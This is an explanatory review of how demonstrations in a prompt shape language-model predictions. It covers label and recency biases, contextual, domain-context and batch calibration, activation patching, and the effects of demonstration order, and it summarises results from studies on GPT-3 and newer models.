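# How examples in a prompt shape a language model's predictions

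## What a demonstration is and how it can change an answer

A demonstration is a worked example in a prompt, made up of an input and its answer. The query is the new input at the end of the prompt. Demonstrations can change how a language model answers the query without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is called in-context learning. For example, the same model can classify a film review when the prompt contains a few labelled reviews, and translate a sentence when the prompt contains a few translated sentences.

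The usual definitions go back to GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 25.3% with one demonstration and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, another question set, it rose only from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues suspected that demonstrations helped more on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to the model. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training.

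Newer models benefit less reliably from demonstrations. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave strong models eight examples of worked reasoning and found that accuracy was mostly no better than with no examples, and sometimes worse. The examples mainly set the format of the output. Demonstrations can still help with simple classification. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, with the largest gains on tasks where the model had done worst without them.

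### A small sentiment prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied how unstable GPT-3's answers were, and illustrated the problem with a prompt small enough to take apart:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The top two lines are demonstrations, and "Amazing" is the query. "Negative" and "Positive" are label words, each standing for a class. Together they make up the label space, the set of answers the task allows. The input-label mapping is the rule that pairs complaints with "Negative" and praise with "Positive". The template is the fixed wording and layout around the inputs and labels, which includes "Input:", "Sentiment:" and the line breaks.

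Removing the prompt's top two lines makes it zero-shot, the baseline for measuring what demonstrations add. This baseline varies between studies. GPT-3's zero-shot prompts generally contained an instruction in plain English, whereas *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave the model only the input. Layout can also differ. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank layout for the prompts with demonstrations and a different one for the zero-shot prompts. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% with many, so the ten-point gain from zero-shot to many demonstrations combines the effects of the demonstrations and the layout.

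### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full computation; its last step, for a token *w* with logit *z*, is

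$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, adds it to the prompt and starts again.

Classification can make do with a single step. After the final "Sentiment:", the experimenter looks up the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative", ignores every other token, and rescales the two so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "Positive", 0.10 to "Negative" and the remaining 0.60 to other tokens. The rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the prediction is "Positive". Min and colleagues write the rule for *k* demonstrations as

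$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

with *C* for the label space, *x* for the query and each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ for a demonstration. The zero-shot rule is the same with the pairs left out. Where an answer runs to several tokens, Brown and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the complete answers, usually per token, so that a long answer would not lose merely because it was long.

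Rescaling hides changes in the total probability of the two label words. Demonstrations may raise both together, say from a total of 0.40 to 0.95, simply because the text now looks like a list in which one of the two always comes next. The prediction stays the same, but the difference would be considerable if the model had to write its answer freely.

### How earlier text reaches the answer

GPT-3 and most of its successors are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a state, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The state starts as a representation of the token, and each layer in turn adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the state at each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. The model computes the logits from the state at the last position after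 the last layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of a head into two separate matters: which positions it draws from, and what it carries over from them. At position *i*, a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

to the running state. Here $x_j$ is the state at position *j*, *W* is a matrix fixed in training, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. An induction head, for instance, puts its weight on whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their contributions add up, which is why a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave its neighbours' alone.

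The condition *j* ≤ *i* lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the sentiment prompt, the final "Sentiment:" can draw on everything before it, and "Beautiful film" can draw on "Subpar acting" and its label. But the model processes "Subpar acting" exactly as it would if nothing followed, and neither demonstration's internal state depends on the query. Swapping the two demonstrations therefore changes the internal states of both, although the prompt still contains the same two labeled reviews. This makes an order effect possible, but its size can only be determined by experiment.

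### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component, or removing part of a prompt, to see what changes. The crudest way to disable a head is to replace its output with zeros; a milder way is to replace it with the head's average output over many inputs. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states that never arise in normal use, so a wrong answer may result from the unusual state rather than the loss of the head's function. Removing text can also make the result hard to interpret. If the "Beautiful film" demonstration is cut from the sentiment prompt, the only "Positive" goes with it, and the experimenter cannot tell which loss mattered.

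Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts about where the Colosseum and the Louvre are. Carried over to the sentiment prompt, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the probability of "Positive".
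2. Exchange the two labels, run the model on this altered prompt, and save its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved in step 2.
4. See whether the probability of "Positive" has moved towards its value under the altered prompt.
5. Repeat for the other heads.

Because the two prompts differ only in their labels, a shift in step 4 suggests that the head handles label information. A head that only helps with English grammar should not cause a shift.

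Patching from the altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Patching from the original into the altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, disrupting one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which become active when another head fails. In one case the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a patching experiment would have shown only the remaining 30%. Patching results also may not extend to kinds of prompts that the researcher didn't try.

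### What an experimenter can vary

Zhao and colleagues divide a prompt into its format, its examples and their order. Min and colleagues also separate the examples' labels from their inputs, so an experimenter can change four things. In the sentiment prompt, an experimenter could replace "Subpar acting" with "Dull script" and keep its label (the choice of demonstrations), swap "Negative" and "Positive" (the labels), put the example about the film before the one about the acting (the order), or write "Review:" instead of "Input:" (the format, or template).

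Changing only one of them is harder than it looks. A new random draw of demonstrations will usually alter how many carry each label. A new order may alter which label comes last, and models tend to favour answers near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recent studies have become more careful about controlling such changes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, balances the labels wherever possible so that a gain cannot come from a shift in the overall mix of answers. For each task and number of demonstrations, it uses the same ten sets of demonstrations for all queries, and it keeps the instruction template the same from 0 demonstrations to 32.

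### When probabilities move and predictions do not

Zhao and colleagues also ran the sentiment prompt with "N/A" in place of "Amazing". A string with no sentiment should score 50% "Positive", but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%, even though the prompt contained one demonstration of each class.

Odds of 61.8 to 38.2 are about 1.62 to 1. Suppose for simplicity that the prompt multiplies the odds of "Positive" by 1.62 for every query, which is the same as adding 0.48 to the gap between the two logits. The table applies that shift to eight invented queries, with a probability of 0.5 as the cut-off for predicting "Positive".

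| Query | Probability of "Positive" without the shift | With the shift | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Negative, unchanged |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Negative, unchanged |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | Negative, unchanged |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.41 | Negative, unchanged |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Changes to Positive |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.71 | Positive, unchanged |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Positive, unchanged |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Positive, unchanged |

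Every probability rises, and the average goes from 0.43 to 0.51, but only the prediction for query 5 changes. A shift of this size can flip only queries that started between 0.38 and 0.50. Accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points if query 5 is actually a negative review and rises by the same amount if it is positive, which would make the biased prompt look better. The change in accuracy doesn't reflect the shifts in the other seven probabilities.

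The harm is greater when the probabilities for many queries are close to the cut-off. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 test inputs and found that GPT-3 often called negative reviews positive with high confidence. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68, without changing the probabilities, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. The model had separated the good reviews from the bad quite well, and most of the error came from a cut-off that was too low.

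### Base models, instruction-tuned models and two ways to read an answer

A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation, and it usually receives its prompt in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Much of the early work on demonstrations used base models. Min and colleagues, for example, used the base version of GPT-3.

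The same demonstrations can work differently on a base model and an instruction-tuned one. For some of its tasks, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gave models four question-answer pairs as plain text, under a line asking them to continue the pattern. In the chat format, an instruction-tuned model would have answered the last question instead. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that instruction tuning strengthened the learning of input-label mappings, but strengthened the use of the semantic prior even more. The semantic prior is what a model already associates with an input and a label word from training.

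Base models also vary in how they respond to worked examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics and medical calculations, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. With worked examples, the share of problems solved rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five, although the paper concludes that the examples help base models. On the medical problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 52% to 72%, while Llama-3B fell from 62% to 46%.

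Results also depend on whether the experimenter compares label probabilities or lets the model write an answer, which must then be matched to a label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* let the model produce up to three tokens, matched the first word to a label, and dropped outputs that matched none. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out any benefit demonstrations have in getting the model to reply with a label word.

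Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models to see whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the written answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the two disagreed for 51.4% of questions with Llama2-7b-Chat and for 13.2% with the 70-billion-weight version. A model may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and then the first-token probabilities of the letters are a poor guide to what it writes. Wang and colleagues also added a dummy example to the prompts for a set of opinion questions, with placeholder text for the question and options and "C" as the answer. By first-token probability, the larger Llama model then chose "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only instructed it to begin with a letter. Its written answers remained more evenly spread across the options.

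Those models are now old, and the disagreement had already shrunk with size. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models without demonstrations. In a preliminary check on 51 models, accuracy improved with model size in much the same way whether the model wrote its answer or the answer options were scored by their probability after the question. That check compared average accuracy, so the two methods may still differ on particular questions. When each option was instead turned into a full statement and the statements were ranked by likelihood, accuracy rose only slowly with size.

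People who build on these models care most about the written answer. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends examples as a reliable way to steer the format, tone and structure of a reply, and also as a way to improve accuracy. An experiment that compares only the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" cannot detect a change in tone or structure, because the experimenter has already fixed the form of the answer.

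## Bias towards frequent and recent answers

A prompt can favour one answer whatever the query is, as the 61.8% score for "N/A" showed. Zhao and colleagues traced this in GPT-3 to three biases. Majority label bias favours the most frequent answer in the demonstrations. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. Common token bias favours words that were frequent in the model's training text, so it can occur even without demonstrations.

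Majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a prompt has three positive reviews and one negative one, and a positive review comes last. If the model then answers "Positive" too often, any of the three could be responsible. An experimenter can test for majority label bias by changing the number of positive demonstrations while keeping the last one the same, and for recency bias by reordering the demonstrations without changing any of them. If the model still prefers an answer when the prompt has no demonstrations, that preference can't come from either of these biases, and may be common token bias.

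### The original tests on GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four demonstrations, varied the number and order of the positive ones, and counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a balanced set of queries. When one class had more demonstrations, the model usually chose that class far more often than the other. When two positive demonstrations came before two negative ones, it chose "Negative" far more often than "Positive".

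Recency bias could also outweigh majority label bias. With one prompt, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative" although three quarters of the demonstrations were positive. This prompt appears in the paper's text as "P P N", but every prompt had four demonstrations according to the chart's caption, so the order was presumably P P P N.

The same model also repeated demonstrated answers in LAMA, a test of factual recall with prompts such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, when only 24.7% should have. Zhao and colleagues broke the repetition down by position:

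| Position of the demonstration | How often the model gave its answer | How often that answer was correct | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| 4 (last) | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The model gave the third answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. The model gave the last answer 2.5 times as often as it was correct, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 times for the others. The rates in the second column add up to 97%, well above the overall 50.2%, perhaps because several demonstrations sometimes shared an answer, which was then counted once for each position.

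When a prompt has only one demonstration, that demonstration's label is the majority label. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often repeated it, which could make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the smaller GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% with one demonstration. The 175-billion-weight version's accuracy rose on all six classification tasks. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a much smaller drop for GPT-4o-mini on a four-class task. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, went from 0.845 zero-shot to 0.825 with one demonstration and 0.897 with eight. The drop of 0.02 could have causes other than the model repeating the demonstration's label.

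Zhao and colleagues also used DBPedia to study common token bias. The dataset's topics are equally frequent, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label words, a word's frequency on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model predicted its class zero-shot.

Newer models still favour some label words over others, but not necessarily because those words are more common. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion weights, and examined cases where a model gave the same label to at least 80% of the queries. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model favoured the more common word only 7 times. The model's own zero-shot preference was a better predictor, matching the favoured word in 33 of 45 cases.

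### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues observed that the three biases typically shift the probabilities in the same direction for all queries. They proposed measuring this shift and removing it, a method they called contextual calibration:

1. Keep the demonstrations, their order and the template exactly as they are.
2. Replace the query with a content-free input, such as "N/A".
3. Record the rescaled probability of each label word. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string.
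4. Run the real query and divide each label's probability by the one recorded in step 3.
5. Choose the label with the largest result.

With *D* for the demonstrations and *x* for the query, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid D, x)}{P(y \mid D, \text{N/A})}$$

In the sentiment prompt, "N/A" scores 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative". Suppose a real query scores 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing these by the "N/A" scores gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". The prediction changes to "Negative" because the query scored lower on "Positive" than an input with no content. With two labels, the method is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, so a query that scores 0.65 would stay "Positive".

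The method needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations, and it often improved accuracy substantially. With four demonstrations, it raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AGNews, a news classification task, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. It made little difference where accuracy was already high. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, the largest model went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

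Calibration reduced the drop from zero-shot to one demonstration less than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, the drop disappeared in three of four tasks. In the results table, however, the smaller model still lost 3.6 points on AGNews and 2.0 on TREC, a question classification task, compared with 11.7 and 6.7 before calibration.

The correction also applies only to the prompt it was measured on. If a system chooses new demonstrations for each query, it has to measure the bias again each time, which *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes can take too much computation. With three content-free inputs, every query would take four runs of the model instead of one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another problem. When a label is longer than one token, contextual calibration uses only the first token, such as "Ab"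 in "Abbreviation".

### When a content-free input misjudges the bias

Contextual calibration assumes that the model has the same bias on "N/A" as on real queries. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of content-free inputs suggests that this is only roughly true. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man."

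One problem is that "N/A" may not be neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that calibrating GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on "N/A" pushed its answers in sentiment tasks towards the positive class. This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as mildly negative, because calibration would then correct for a negative bias that real reviews don't trigger.

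Contextual calibration has more trouble with tasks that compare two texts, such as QNLI, in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Dividing by the probabilities from this "N/A" prompt then penalises that answer for every real pair. On Google's PaLM 2-S, contextual calibration lowered QNLI accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%.

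"N/A" also can't reveal a bias that comes from the subject matter. Fei and colleagues had GPT-J classify tweets as hate speech or neutral. The model had no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. They used the term domain-label bias for this effect, in which the task's vocabulary favours one label even when the words form no message.

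To correct for domain-label bias, domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test texts. It draws 20 strings of average length, averages the label probabilities across them, and divides by that average as before. On three tweet tasks with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 with eight demonstrations averaged 47.4 in macro-F1, an F1 score that gives each class equal weight. Contextual calibration raised the score to 49.8 and domain-context calibration raised it to 61.8. Doubling the number of demonstrations without calibration raised it only to 48.0.

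Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, does without artificial inputs. It estimates the bias from the model's average output over a batch of real queries, whose labels it doesn't need to know. For two labels, let *s*(*x*) be the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". The rule is then to answer "Positive" if

$$s(x) > \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(x_i)$$

where *M* is the number of queries in the batch. Suppose four queries have gaps of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Without calibration, all four come out "Positive". Their average is 1.0, so after calibration the top two stay "Positive" and the others become "Negative". The method needs no extra runs of the model, and about ten unlabelled queries were enough for good results.

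Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-S with one demonstration per class:

| Accuracy | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

Random words also fail on QNLI because they don't form a sensible question and answer. On the larger PaLM 2-L, all three methods improved the average, and batch calibration again did best.

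Batch calibration cannot distinguish a biased model from a batch whose correct answers are mostly the same. If all four queries in the example really were positive, the correction would introduce two errors. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested models that screen prompts for harmful content. For most of them, batch calibration did worse than contextual calibration at matching confidence to accuracy, and the paper suggests that skewed test labels were the cause.

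Guo and Yuan repeated the comparison on newer models, using 45 cases in which a model gave nearly all queries the same label even though the demonstrations were balanced. Contextual and domain-context calibration each repaired 16. Batch calibration restored an even mix of labels in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the model's scores contained no usable information about the query, so moving the cut-off couldn't help. Their test queries were balanced, which suits batch calibration best.

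### Demonstrations that all carry the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the extreme case of majority label bias, in which all the demonstrations have the same label. The main task was to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Liu gave each of six base models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and then a query that described a dog. Liu counted an answer as correct if "dog" had a higher probability than "cat".

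| Model | Accuracy with eight "cat" labels | Accuracy with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Three of these models also scored close to 0% on simple sentiment, temperature and size tasks. The reverse test, in which every demonstration was labeled "dog" and the queries were cats, gave similar results.

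Qwen3-8B got 42% of the queries right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" in the prompt, and none with eight "cat" labels. Seven out of eight is already a large majority, but the eighth "cat" also removes the only "dog" from the prompt. A single correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when Liu put it immediately before the query, but had no effect when it came first.

Liu concludes that a model treats the words in the label position as a complete list of possible answers. Liu tested this by replacing the labels with nonsense. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", four models put more than 92% of the probability on "foo". When the labels were a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models put a combined 42% to 67% on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which was not one of the labels. Liu considers this hard to reconcile with Bayesian accounts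 of in-context learning.

The idea of a complete list is too strong, however, because leaving a label out makes it less likely but doesn't exclude it. With the mixed nonsense labels, a third or more of the probability went to words outside the list. Liu also ran a task with four animals, comparing prompts that demonstrated all four labels with prompts that left out "dog". For queries about dogs, leaving it out lowered the probability of "dog" from 32.7% to 3.5% in Pythia-1B, from 56.3% to 34.5% in Llama-3.2-1B, and from 82.0% to 40.9% in Qwen3-8B.

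To find where in the model the effect arises, Liu used activation patching on Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Liu copied the attention output at the last position in three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost as high as the 0.443 with balanced labels, and Liu reports an average recovery of 98.4%. Patching these layers is therefore enough to restore the answer. But disabling the two attention heads that most promoted the repeated label didn't restore "dog", so the model must have other ways of producing the same error. The effect was more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where the best three layers recovered only 42% of the gap.

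Liu also read off predictions from the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly every query, even with eight "cat" labels, but by layer 14 it no longer did for any query. The model had evidently computed the right answer before later layers replaced it.

Contextual calibration removed only part of the effect. Liu tested it on Pythia-1B with three tasks that all started at 0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% on arithmetic and 60% on the animal task, but stayed at 0% on a negation task. Liu describes the animal result as 40 points of error that survive calibration, but this measures the gap from a perfect score. The same model scored only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison, so calibration may have recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the imbalance. The negation task is better evidence that a shifted cut-off isn't the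 whole problem.

Liu measured accuracy only on the class opposite the demonstrated label, reasoning that the other class would be trivially correct. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs, but it would get 100% on cats and 50% on a balanced test. A score of 0% therefore means that the model always repeated the demonstrated label, not that it did worse than guessing overall. The tasks were also very easy, most experiments used ten test items per class, and no model had more than 8 billion weights.

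It is also unclear how far the effect extends to chat models. Two instruction-tuned models still lost 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the prompt as plain text. In the chat format, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels than with balanced ones.

### Newer and larger models

Greater size and instruction tuning seem to weaken majority label bias. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, repeats the sentiment test with every unequal mix of four labels. It measures the link between the majority label and the prediction on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The link was 0.33 for the base model with 2 billion weights and 0.12 for the one with 7 billion. After instruction tuning, the figures were 0.04 and 0.01.

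Much larger commercial models were still sensitive to the mix of labels on harder tasks. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether skin lesions were malignant. The share of test images the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the share of malignant examples in the prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini behaved similarly when asked to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, while Claude declined to answer too often to be included. The models also picked up different rates for different groups of patients. If the malignant examples came mostly from patients with one skin tone, the models predicted malignancy more often for that group.

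A model can be right to follow the label frequencies in its prompt. If a quarter of the lesions in a clinic are malignant, a prompt with the same share of malignant examples gives the model useful information. Following the frequencies becomes a bias when the prompt's share differs from the clinic's, and Xu and colleagues recommend matching the two both overall and within each group.

Balanced labels don't guarantee balanced answers either. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, all five models nearly always answered "circle" when the label words were "circle" and "square", regardless of how the demonstrations were arranged. All five did well with "strong" and "weak". Three of the five are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, but Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 also gave one-sided answers for many pairs. A model that nearly always gives the same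 label scores about 50% on a balanced test, as random guessing would. Experimenters can distinguish the two by checking how often the model gives each label.

Some of these results fit recency bias. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels, all five models favoured "modern" when the "modern" demonstrations came last. Others show the opposite. When "true" and "false" alternated, starting with "true", an odd number of demonstrations ended on "true" and contained one more "true" than "false". Recency bias and majority label bias would both produce more "true" answers. But with ten or more demonstrations, Llama-3 answered "true" for 28% to 44% of queries when the number was odd, and for 79% to 91% when it was even. The biases Zhao and colleagues described are therefore not a reliable guide to which label a newer model will favour.

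"Recency bias" can also mean a preference for the last option in a multiple-choice question with no demonstrations, as in the *Salamandra Technical Report*. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of relevant information in the input had a pronounced effect on models with fewer than 32 billion weights and almost none on models that reason at length before they answer. Neither result shows whether a model repeats the last demonstrated label.

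The closest evidence on more recent commercial models comes from conversations. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no judgements on code, online comments and meals. Some items came alone, and others followed 5 to 50 questions whose answers were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The earlier answers shifted the verdict towards the majority by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model had been undecided. Five questions had as much influence as fifty. The one-sided answers had the same effect whether they came early or late in the conversation, so there was no sign of recency bias. The pull towards the frequent answer resembles majority label bias, but Temkit distinguishes the two because the earlier turns were full exchanges rather than labelled demonstrations.

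## Order and position of the demonstrations

Order sensitivity is the spread in a model's accuracy when the same demonstrations appear in different orders. Recency bias, the tendency to predict the last label in the prompt, is one possible cause, since a new order can change which label comes last. But accuracy can also change when two demonstrations with the same label trade places. That swap leaves the sequence of labels unchanged, so recency bias can't explain the difference.

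Whether order should matter depends on how the model uses its demonstrations. Bayesian updating on independent examples gives the same result in any order, and order had almost no effect on a transformer trained for Bayesian prediction in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026). The result of gradient descent depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time.

### Early results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

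Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2 and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every order of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, which is near chance, to 93.4%. Order mattered as much as the choice of demonstrations, and sometimes more. The researchers considered recency bias a partial explanation.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether some orders are better than others. They tried all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations, two from each class, on four sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Accuracy varied less in larger models on SST-2, but this trend was weaker on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. In the paper's main results, the standard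 deviation of the largest GPT-3's accuracy was 0.6 points on SST-2 and 7.3 on Subj.

A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. But the larger model's accuracy on SST-2 barely varied. Its standard deviation was 0.6 points, or one or two of the 256 test sentences, so its ranking of the orders was probably mostly noise. The drop between the two GPT-2 models is stronger evidence that a good order for one model can be a bad one for another.

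Two positive and two negative demonstrations allow six label sequences, and the best ones also differed from model to model. If recency bias caused most of the spread and worked the same way in every model, the same sequences should have done badly in all of them.

Most of the failing orders led the model to predict one label far too often. Contextual calibration, which should reduce this bias, raised accuracy considerably, but the variance across orders remained high. Either the calibration misestimated the bias for some orders, or the order also affected how well the model could distinguish the two classes.

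### Choosing an order by entropy

The obvious way to find a good order is to test the candidates on labelled examples, but someone with only four demonstrations has none to spare. Lu and colleagues had the model generate its own test inputs:

1. Put the demonstrations in each candidate order and let the model continue the text, so that it writes new examples in the same style.
2. Pool the new inputs from all orders and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
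3. For each order, have the model classify every input in the pool.
4. Score each order by the entropy of the predictions, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. Global entropy, or GlobalE, applies it to the predicted labels. If $p_m^v$ is the share of inputs that receive label *v* under order *m*, then

$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

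With a pool of ten inputs, an order scores 0.47 bits if the model labels nine of them positive, and 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, if it labels five positive. Local entropy, or LocalE, takes the entropy of the label probabilities for each input and averages the results. It gives low scores to orders that make the model very confident on every input.

Across eleven classification tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% relative to the average order, and LocalE by 9.6%. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-weight GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%, compared with 88.9% for the actual four best orders. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%, which left little room for improvement.

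GlobalE does not check whether predictions are correct, so a model that guessed at random would split its answers evenly and score close to the maximum. The method worked because bad orders usually failed by favouring one label. It could mislead on a task where most of the correct answers are the same.

### Order compared with the choice of demonstrations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured how much order matters compared with the choice of demonstrations. They tested 15 models, most with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, on classification and on open-ended tasks such as mathematics. (Their account of the earlier work is unreliable. It says that Zhao and colleagues blamed GPT-3's reliance on early demonstrations, when they had blamed its reliance on late ones.)

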